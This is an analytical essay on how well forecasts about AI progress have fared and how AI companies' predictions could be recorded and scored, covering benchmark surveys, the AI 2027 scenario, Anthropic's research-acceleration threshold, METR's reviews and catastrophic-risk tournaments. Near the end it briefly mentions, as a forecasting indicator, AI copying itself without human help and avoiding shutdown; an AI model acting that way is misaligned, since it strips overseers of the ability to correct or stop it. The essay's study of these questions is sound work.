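AI Digest's survey and the *AI 2027* scenario both included predictions for 2025, some of them about the same measures. Survey respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, so Epoch AI could check how close the median forecast was to the result and how often the ranges contained it.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
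|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
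| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The two closest results are less impressive than they look. The RE-Bench result left out two of the seven tasks. On FrontierMath, the median answer was far too low among people who responded before OpenAI announced its o3 model and somewhat too high among those who responded afterwards. These errors happened to cancel when the organizers combined the groups.

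Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents left and suggests two causes. Some respondents assumed the test would stay hard instead of extending the trend in scores, and others thought companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected too much, partly because scores often rise quickly once models start making progress on a benchmark. Epoch AI could not fully explain why scores stopped near 81%, since the models in its own runs had together solved 87% of the problems.

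The forecast for revenue was about half the true figure, and the outdated starting value explains only part of the error. The forecast for public concern was about three times too high. A forecast that concern would stay at 0.45% would have been off by less than 0.2 percentage points, while the median forecast was off by almost 1.4. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a low round number, such as 1% or 2%.

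If respondents were well calibrated, about 80% of their ranges should have contained the results. Across the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 ranges (81%) did, compared with 145 of 222 (65%) on the two questions about revenue and public concern. This suggests that respondents understood their uncertainty about test scores better than their uncertainty about AI's effects on the world. But only two questions covered those effects, and on most questions well under half of the respondents gave a range. The OSWorld share may also be based on the result that Epoch AI first published, before the correction to 72.6%.

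The survey could not show whether people who expect human-level AI soon are better forecasters than those who expect it later. On the benchmark questions, respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 averaged −0.014 and the rest averaged +0.059 (higher is better), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Epoch AI notes that two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about how close those scores bring us to human-level AI.

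The survey's rankings also need careful reading. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 overall, but eighth among the 138 people who forecast before the o3 announcement, when everyone had less information. Two of his colleagues came 10th and 16th overall, but the AI Futures Project lists only staff who agreed to show their names. Eli Lifland, who was in charge of resolving the questions and chose the scoring method, also took part and kept his result anonymous. He disclosed this, but readers cannot check whether any of his rulings helped him.

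The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* by comparing the actual rate of progress on each predicted quantity with the rate in the scenario. It concluded that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, as predicted in the scenario. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, although the group is very unsure about the size of the largest training runs, which companies keep secret.

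The overall result also depends on how the group combined its 15 predictions. It averaged within categories first, because seven of the predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the average. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group's reason is sensible, but forecasters should choose a method before they see the results. Its judgment that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace deserves less weight, because the group graded itself and admits that at least one of those predictions was already true when published.

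A score of 65% also does not mean that the group's forecasts were off by a third, because the scenario described one possible path and gave no probabilities for its yearly figures. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was already later than the scenario's. Scoring the group as forecasters would require the ranges they would have given for each quantity in April 2025.

One prediction that fell behind was about how much AI speeds up AI research. The group's starting estimate of the effect in early 2025 was too high. It cites a randomized trial by METR in which experienced open-source developers could use AI tools on some programming tasks but not on others. Experts had expected the tools to save time, but the developers took longer with them, at a time when programming benchmark scores were rising quickly.

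The trial tested tools from early 2025 in one kind of work, so it does not measure the effect of current tools. The AI Futures Project also reports a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, whose median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed. Self-reports are weaker evidence than a trial, and the AI Futures Project adds that research speeds up less than coding does, because researchers must still wait for computing power. Productivity forecasts will stay hard to score unless somebody keeps running trials.

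### Crowds on forecasting sites

An older analysis by Metaculus staff examined the site's resolved questions about AI. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the crowd's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. Metaculus also calculates its own prediction, which gives more weight to people with good records and then moves the result further from 50%. That prediction scored 0.182. Both scores are better than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

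The staff were answering a critic who had called the crowd's performance near chance because it scored 0.237 on a smaller set of questions. They argued convincingly that even a very good forecaster can score near 0.2 when the questions are uncertain. In their simulations, a crowd whose probabilities were exactly right would still have scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

But 50% was too easy a baseline on Dillon's 41 questions, and it may have been here too. If a share b of the questions resolve to yes, forecasting b for every question gives a Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.207 when b is about 29% and 0.182 when b is about 24%. So if fewer than about 29% of the questions resolved to yes, as on Dillon's list, a forecaster who knew only that share would have beaten the crowd by forecasting it for every question.

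The crowd did better on 88 questions about quantities and dates, with an average CRPS of 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. Metaculus's own prediction did slightly worse than the crowd, at 0.103. The crowd was overconfident on some of the questions with the worst scores, and Metaculus's prediction added to the overconfidence by making the crowd's forecasts more extreme. An even spread is again an easy baseline to beat, because it ignores the latest value and the trend. The questions also covered laws, company funding and export bans, so a good average does not show that the crowd can predict when a technical breakthrough will happen.

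Crowds have an excellent record across all subjects combined. *The knowability of the future* covers about a million resolved contracts from four prediction markets, in twelve subject areas and over periods from hours to years. Events happened about as often as the market prices implied, even when traders had little information, though the study also found systematic biases. This overall result doesn't show that AI forecasts are accurate, because a large error in a small field barely changes the total. If AI made up 1% of the contracts priced at 50%, and 70% of those AI events happened, events at that price would still happen 50.2% of the time overall, assuming the other contracts were perfectly calibrated. That is too close to 50% for anyone to notice the error.

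Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis show how badly a crowd can misjudge a single breakthrough. A related question, shown on Metaculus' *Next millenium prize problem solved by AI* in November 2025 or later, had a median date of December 2059, from only 21 forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and a week before Alpöge announced one, they expected it in about 2035. Because many people don't update their forecasts, Mowshowitz assumes the crowd really expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

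AI forecasters could also miss the proof of a Millennium Prize Problem. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. P versus NP is another Millennium Prize Problem, and after the proof, the market price on its being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the new one was an overreaction.

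On Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 forecasters from the same crowd gave a 58% chance, apparently well before either of the 2026 proofs. They seem to have expected a major problem to be solved without expecting it to be this one. A median of 2035 also allows some chance of a proof in 2026, and nobody can calculate how badly the crowd did without knowing that chance.

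### Which questions people asked, and which have resolved

The table sorts the main results by whether forecasters expected too little progress or change, or too much.

| Forecasts | Expected too little | About right | Expected too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH | | |
| XPT, 2022 | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, Mathematical Olympiad | | Green hydrogen, carbon capture |
| AI Digest survey, winter 2024–25 | Cybench, OSWorld, revenue | FrontierMath, RE-Bench (incomplete result) | SWE-bench Verified, public concern |
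| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | OpenAI's revenue, slightly | Computing power | SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's valuation, speed-up of AI research |
| Experts on METR's trial | | | Developers' speed |
| Metaculus, November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | | |

In 2021 and 2022, several groups of forecasters underestimated AI performance on every benchmark listed. The forecasts for 2025 erred in both directions. Forecasters may have learned from the earlier surprises. But AI Digest's respondents were also different people, half of whom expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030, so they might have given higher forecasts in 2022 as well.

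The second half of the conclusion has less support. Forecasters overestimated public concern and how much AI would help developers, but they greatly underestimated revenue, which is also an effect of AI on the world. It is safer to conclude that they are less accurate about effects and can err in either direction. Epoch AI plausibly suggests that this is because forecasters had less good data on effects to extrapolate from.

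Question writers influence the results too. They tend to choose unsolved benchmarks that companies are trying to improve on, and they ask for the best score anyone achieves. That score can rise but never fall, so a forecaster who expects little change can be badly wrong only by guessing too low. If question writers asked more often about hospital waiting times or the cost of legal advice, the record might contain many more forecasts that were too optimistic.

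Early resolution also affects the table. The XPT question about the Mathematical Olympiad asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it is in the table only because AI won. Without that question, the average probability that experts gave the AI outcomes rises from 24.6% to 30.0%, and the superforecasters' average rises from 9.7% to 12.2%. Both groups still look too cautious, and the experts still look better. The Riemann forecast of 2059 has the same problem. The same Metaculus question also includes a forecast of 2052 for another of the prize problems, the Yang–Mills mass gap, and that forecast cannot count as a success for decades.

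The other 134 XPT questions may change these findings. The next group resolves in 2030 and includes a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

The way forecasters revise their predictions can indicate how accurate they are before outcomes are known. A forecaster who has taken all the available evidence into account should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Sarma and colleagues report that, between two large surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. They also report that forecasts from markets and from models based on computing power have moved earlier. Repeated shifts in one direction suggest that forecasters respond too slowly to news, although a run of real surprises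 could produce the same pattern. Kokotajlo's dates have not shifted consistently in one direction, since they moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

LEAP's repeated surveys can test whether forecasters have caught up. In its April and May 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest METR time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of December. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

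On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts had expected an increase of 1.9 hours in about eight months, and 1.6 hours of that increase came within three weeks. The public's median forecast was already too low, and the experts' and superforecasters' medians will be too if any model's result is another 25 minutes longer by the deadline. These comparisons are interim because the deadline has not passed.

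### Whose forecasts deserve more weight

The records don't support a general preference for experts or superforecasters. In the XPT, experts gave more probability than superforecasters to what AI achieved after 2022, but the two groups were equally accurate across all subjects. Their positions on AI have since partly reversed. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. The superforecasters' excessive caution about AI in the XPT is therefore a misleading guide to the superforecasters in LEAP. The two studies also recruited different kinds of experts.

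The case for using a group's median instead of one person's forecast is stronger, but averaging removes only the errors that people don't share. Suppose that everyone's forecast has a common error of b, plus an individual error that varies independently with a standard deviation of s. The expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is then

b² + s²/n.

If individual errors vary by 10 percentage points and all forecasters share an error of 2, averaging 300 forecasts reduces the typical error from 10.2 points to 2.1. If the shared error is 20 points, about the size of the miss on Cybench, averaging reduces the typical error only from 22.4 to 20.0. Most forecasters missed the rise of language models in 2021 and 2022, so asking more of them would have helped very little.

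A trend line can be wrong in the same way as the crowd, because people often extrapolate from the same figures, as many of AI Digest's respondents did with revenue. On Cybench, though, extending the trend would apparently have helped. The XPT results are a good reason to start from trend lines for measures with several years of data, and to ask anyone who departs from the trend to explain why. A benchmark released last month has no trend to extend, and neither does a yes-or-no question such as whether a theorem has a proof. In those cases, the record's keepers could use the median of a mixed panel, and also record each group's median separately in case the relative accuracy of experts and superforecasters reverses again.

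## Recording the predictions of AI companies

A prediction record needs forecasts from AI companies as well as outside panels, because company staff often work with new models long before the public hears of them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a model may already be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation. However, the record's keepers need to handle the companies' forecasts differently from other forecasts.

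A company that forecasts its own progress has private evidence, often measures the result itself, and has money at stake, as the sponsor of a drug trial does. Unlike the sponsor, who can't make a useless drug work, an AI company can also help bring about what it predicts. If a chief executive says that AI will soon write most of the company's code, managers can tell programmers to use AI more, and the prediction may come true without any improvement in the company's models. A company can also prevent what it predicts, for example by warning that its next model will be dangerous and then delaying it. An entry should therefore list the company decisions that the forecast assumes.

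The direction of an AI company's bias is also harder to guess than a drug sponsor's. A sponsor nearly always wants its drug to look effective, whereas an AI company may want to look fast to investors and careful to regulators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale as describing a business built on "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. On that reading, a statement that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is both a safety warning and good news for shareholders. The record's keepers therefore can't correct for bias by subtracting a standard amount from every company forecast.

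### The claim that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, which published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He thought that in "three to six months", or between June and September 2025, AI would be writing "90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". He said programmers would still decide what a program should do, how to design it and whether it was secure.

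Amodei gave no probability for this. Earlier in the conversation he had put "70 or 80 percent" on a vaguer prediction, that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields. He was evidently willing to give numbers, and the interviewer could have asked for one here too.

Fortune's reports soon differed from Amodei's claim, and a record compiled from these reports would contain two predictions he never made. That week, Fortune (2025) reported that AI would write 90% "of all the code produced", which is broader than what he said. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) gave the window as six to nine months and the amount as "up to 90%", which is easier to achieve.

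His own words are still ambiguous because he didn't say whose code he meant. He introduced the remark with "what we are finding", where "we" could mean Anthropic or the whole industry. In a 2026 article, Fortune judged the prediction largely true at Anthropic, citing the company's statement that Claude had written almost all of one product, Claude Cowork. Fortune put AI's share of code at about 20% to 40% at most other businesses. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems.

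| Reading of "the code" | Published evidence | Ruling for September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged at Anthropic | "Large majority" by August 2026; nearly all of one product by January 2026 | Unproven |
| Code at most other businesses | About 20% to 40% in January 2026 | No |
| All code everywhere | No complete count, but the figures for other businesses make 90% implausible | Almost certainly no |
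| Code that AI drafted, whether or not anyone kept it | None of the evidence above covers it | Unknown |

"Writing" is ambiguous too. Suppose AI drafts 900 lines, and programmers keep 200 of them and write another 100 themselves. AI has written 90% of all the lines but only 67% of those that end up in the product. AI's share can also reach 90% without programmers writing any less than before, if AI adds nine times as much code as they write.

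The AI Forecast Ledger graded the prediction as missed. That seems right, since an audience at a foreign policy institute would naturally take "the code" to mean code in general. Even on the reading most favorable to Amodei, the evidence comes from after the deadline, and "large majority" could mean 70% or 95%. The entry below would have settled how to grade the prediction on that reading.

| Field | Entry |
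|---|---|
| Exact claim | AI will write at least 90% of the lines that Anthropic merges into its production code in September 2025 |
| Measure and version | Lines added, leaving out copied libraries and automatically generated files; a line counts as AI's if a model wrote it and nobody rewrote it before merging |
| Threshold | 90.0%, before rounding |
| Deadline | 30 September 2025, using evidence available by 31 December |
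| Source of truth | Anthropic's code history, from which an outside auditor draws a sample |
| Probability | Amodei's own figure, given last |
| Conditions | Any company's AI counts; people may assign and review the work |
| Current value | The share for February 2025, counted in the same way |
| Adjudicator | Three programmers with no stake in Anthropic |
| Fallback | If Anthropic withholds the evidence, the entry resolves against it |

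A second entry could record a separate probability for the same question about a named sample of 50 other companies. Amodei might have given 80% for the first entry and 20% for the second, and readers would have known what he meant.

If a company gives an event more than a 50% chance and then withholds the evidence, the keepers record that the event did not happen. If it gave less than 50%, they record that it did. This fallback is stricter than the one for the robotaxi columnist, whose entry becomes void if the data are too poor, because a company that could void an entry by withholding evidence would release only the flattering results. A company that plans to withhold evidence could still predict 50% and accept a Brier score of 0.25, so the keepers should also publish how often each company withholds evidence. When the evidence really is sensitive, the company can show it to the auditor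 alone.

### Goals are not forecasts

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's internal goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He said OpenAI might totally fail to meet these goals, but he thought the public should know about them.

This was more open than keeping the goals private, but a goal is hard to score as a prediction, because someone can sensibly aim for a result that they think has a 30% chance. Altman's announcement also didn't say what an intern can do. Interns read papers, run experiments other people designed, and occasionally have a good idea of their own. An AI might do the first two very well and never do the third. September 2026 has passed, and neither a declaration of success by OpenAI nor its silence could settle whether it met the goal, because OpenAI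 set the goal, built the system and would be judging its own results.

OpenAI could have made the goal checkable in October 2025 by setting aside 20 projects that human interns had recently finished and keeping them out of its models' training data. In September 2026, outside researchers would compare the interns' reports with the AI's reports on the same projects, without knowing which was which. The entry would resolve to yes if they judged the AI's report at least as good on ten or more of the projects. The entry would also need to set limits on computing power and human help, and to record the probability Altman gave to a yes.

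Some evidence suggests that people put too much faith in announced goals. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 markets on the prediction site Manifold in which 1,660 users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The final prices implied that 49.4% would resolve to yes, but only 45.0% did, a gap of 4.4 percentage points. For markets on outside events, the gap was 0.9 points. When the price was 50%, the event happened 39% of the time in personal markets and 47% of the time in markets on outside events.

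This optimism also appeared in markets where the owners of the goals never traded, so their bets on themselves didn't create it. Other users normally bet the price of an outside event down from its 50% starting point towards the lower rate at which such events happen, but they hardly did this with personal goals. Trades by the goal's owner accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the right answer, nearly half of it on the last day, compared with 9% for the market's creator on outside events. Adjusting prices for the usual optimism improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, because traders mainly lacked information about which people would succeed.

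Subtracting 4.4 points from everything an AI company predicts would be a mistake. Manifold's users bet play money, and the typical market lasted about 24 days. The goals belonged to private individuals, who, unlike AI companies, can't hire many more engineers when they fall behind. The prices were the crowd's forecasts, so they don't show how optimistic the people who set the goals were. Those people also usually reported their own results, and the researchers hadn't preregistered their analysis. With AI companies too, outsiders may treat a stated goal as evidence that it will happen, while the company may know much more and reveal it late. The record's keepers should therefore list goals separately from forecasts and ask companies for progress figures well before the deadline.

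### Forecasts that companies already make

OpenAI came close to preregistration with GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), before training ended it registered a prediction of how well the model would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It extrapolated from smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report's graph shows an accurate prediction for one group. According to the report, the predictions for the other groups were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than expected.

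OpenAI's prediction of a model's score from much smaller models was an achievement, but the company published the prediction and the result together, so outsiders couldn't check when it had made the prediction or whether it had made others that failed. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities "before large model training begins" and hoped this would become "a common goal in the field", but it set no schedule. Its system cards for GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025 report test results without any registered predictions to compare them with.

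Companies may also have to give forecasts to a regulator. In July 2025, the European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories define risk tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

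This is close to what a prediction record needs, except that the public may never see it. The full document goes to the EU's AI Office. The companies publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out commercially sensitive material. Signing the code is also voluntary, and Meta declined when it came out. The AI Office could still help a lot by publishing a hash of each estimate when it arrives, and the estimate itself a year or two later.

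### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and has let outsiders examine some of its private evidence, so its predictions are easier to check than most. The hardest prediction to judge concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the threshold for this in Anthropic's safety policy. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning that its models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

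The evaluator METR had already criticized Anthropic's reasoning about automated research. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Anthropic's public risk report for August said AI had significantly sped up the company's work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the confidential version was less definite. Its main estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review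 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but said that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

The public statement was technically consistent with the private figures, but "less than 2" could equally describe 1.1. A probability would have been much clearer. If the estimate was 1.97 and the typical error was 0.2 in either direction, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be about 44%, or somewhat less if the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Readers who see "44%" know that the company may be about to cross the line, but if they see only "not yet", they may think it has plenty of time.

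METR also carried out a longer investigation from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about 15 interviews and access to internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR accepted no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was "developing its artificial intelligence systems" about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks.

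The public can check only part of this. METR found that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR thought that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

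Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, whom Brinsa quotes from AP's reporting, added that the details were commercially sensitive and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is reasonable, particularly for people who think AI is already advancing too fast. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same explanation, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted.

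The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026) used the public version to argue in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation. Four days later, Anthropic announced in the second amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. In a document dated the day before, Anthropic said that its newest released model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future research.

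Anthropic has a good reason to act on expectations. It explains in its filing that much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators". By the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research that caused it is already over. A company that waited for proof would adopt its precautions too late. Anthropic admits in the filing that it has previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards.

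However, the announcement can't be scored as a prediction. Zinner points out that the filing contains no model names and no date or amount for the acceleration. If progress slows in 2027, Anthropic can say that it meant 2028. For a usable entry, Anthropic would give a probability that its benchmark index will rise at least twice as fast between November 2026 and October 2027 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, using METR's main method. For a second entry, it could give a probability that an outside evaluator will attribute at least half of the extra speed to AI.

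Anthropic already seems to have much of the material for such a record. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the internal data it received included "forecasts of a future model's metrics". The redactions kept these forecasts from the public. Anthropic could seal them now and open them in a year or two, when they would be much less useful to competitors. METR could confirm that the sealed forecasts were the ones it had seen, which would prevent Anthropic from sealing several sets and opening only the most accurate.

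An evaluator can do this only if the company can't silence it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the November documents, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. The newer terms are better because readers can at least see where information is missing.

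The keepers should also avoid punishing openness. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the August report full of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. If a record lists Anthropic's doubtful statements, a rival that published none will look better. Sending every company the same questions twice a year reduces this problem, because it shows which companies declined to answer.

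### What could make companies register forecasts

A legislature could require the largest AI companies to forecast when they will cross their own risk thresholds, much as the United States requires sponsors to register clinical trials. The EU's code shows that companies can accept such a duty, but the United States has largely failed to enforce its trial law. If a company could be fined for a wrong forecast, its lawyers would make sure that it predicted nothing definite. The law should therefore penalize companies for failing to register a forecast or report its result, but never for an honest mistake.

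**Securities filings.** Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so companies write prospectuses carefully, and regulators keep every version on file. Zinner could compare three versions of one paragraph that Anthropic filed within 16 days. In the first amendment, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, and in the second, it said that it had met it. Zinner found no separate announcement of this in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

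The threat of lawsuits also encourages vagueness, since "may imminently meet" can hardly turn out to be false. American law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with suitable warnings, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering. Anthropic could therefore give numbers with less legal risk once its shares are trading. Filings will still cover only what matters to investors, and private companies don't have to file.

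A government department or a large bank could refuse to buy AI from companies that don't register forecasts. Medical journals had similar power over researchers, but they used it together, whereas a single buyer that insists on forecasts may end up with a worse model than its competitors. Government purchasing is the most promising option because one rule can cover many departments, though officials in a hurry for the newest model will be tempted to grant exceptions.

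**Outside auditors.** Under a White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to accept outside checks. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled. The commitments are voluntary, and an auditor who depends on a company for fees has a reason to be lenient with it.

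Even so, the auditors look like the best immediate opportunity, because they may see the private evidence a record needs. The keepers should ask each of the six companies to let its auditor confirm the date of every sealed forecast, rule on entries that depend on confidential data, and publish those rulings without the company's approval. This would add little to the cost of the audit. The keepers can make the request before the contracts are signed and publish all six replies, including any refusals.

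## Recording predictions of rare or catastrophic harm

AI companies set risk thresholds because of harms that may never happen, such as an epidemic started with an AI model's help. Governments also act on predictions of such harms, so a record without these predictions would miss some of the most influential claims about AI. But they are very hard to score because catastrophes are rare and forecasters often place them decades away. A warning may also lead people to prevent what it predicts, and nobody would be left to score a correct prediction of human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) adds that good near-term stand-ins for these outcomes are hard to find.

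### How little a non-event shows

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked AI experts and superforecasters about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and about extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median forecasts in the table come from Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute. The last column shows how many similar, independent cases would have to pass without the event before the evidence favoured the superforecasters by ten to one.

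| AI causes | Experts | Superforecasters | Non-events needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | About 680 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | About 22 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | About 11,600 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | About 86 |

The experts gave humanity a 97% chance of avoiding extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%. If humanity does avoid extinction, the likelihood ratio in the superforecasters' favour is only 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or 1.027. Reaching a ratio of ten to one would take ln 10 ÷ ln 1.027, or about 86 such results, but this question can produce only one.

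If extinction did happen, the evidence would favour the experts by about 8 to 1, but nobody would be alive to use it. Scoring rules also fail to reward honest forecasts of extinction, because a forecaster can be scored only if people survive. If she believes the chance of extinction is q and reports p, her expected Brier penalty is (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = 0, whatever she believes. The keepers should therefore register forecasts of extinction but leave them out of every score.

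Estimates of very small probabilities may also depend on how the question is asked. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results noticed that, in a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. An institute employee thought the format probably affected experts and superforecasters less. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be larger than the gap between the two groups. The keepers can show each author both forms, such as "0.4%, or 1 in 250", and ask them to confirm the estimate.

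### Whether good short-run forecasters worry less

Nobody can check the long-run forecasts yet, so it would help to know what the best short-run forecasters predict for the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's first 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

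So readers can't use these results to dismiss either the worried or the unworried as poor forecasters. But the results also don't show that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, because the institute could compare short-run accuracy only with long-run opinions, not with long-run accuracy. There were also few questions, and many had nothing to do with AI.

Another result from the tournament suggests that more short-run questions of the same kind might not help. Karger and colleagues (2025) report that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If both sides expect much the same from the next few years, the outcomes can't show which side is right. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence confirming their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. The pattern would also fit an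 honest belief that the danger will arrive only with much more capable AI.

### Indicators that would change people's minds

A better indicator would be an earlier event on which the two sides do disagree, or which would lead at least one of them to reconsider. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks looking for questions, most of them resolving by 2030, that would change their forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100. Catastrophe meant extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that during this *adversarial collaboration* the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

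One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

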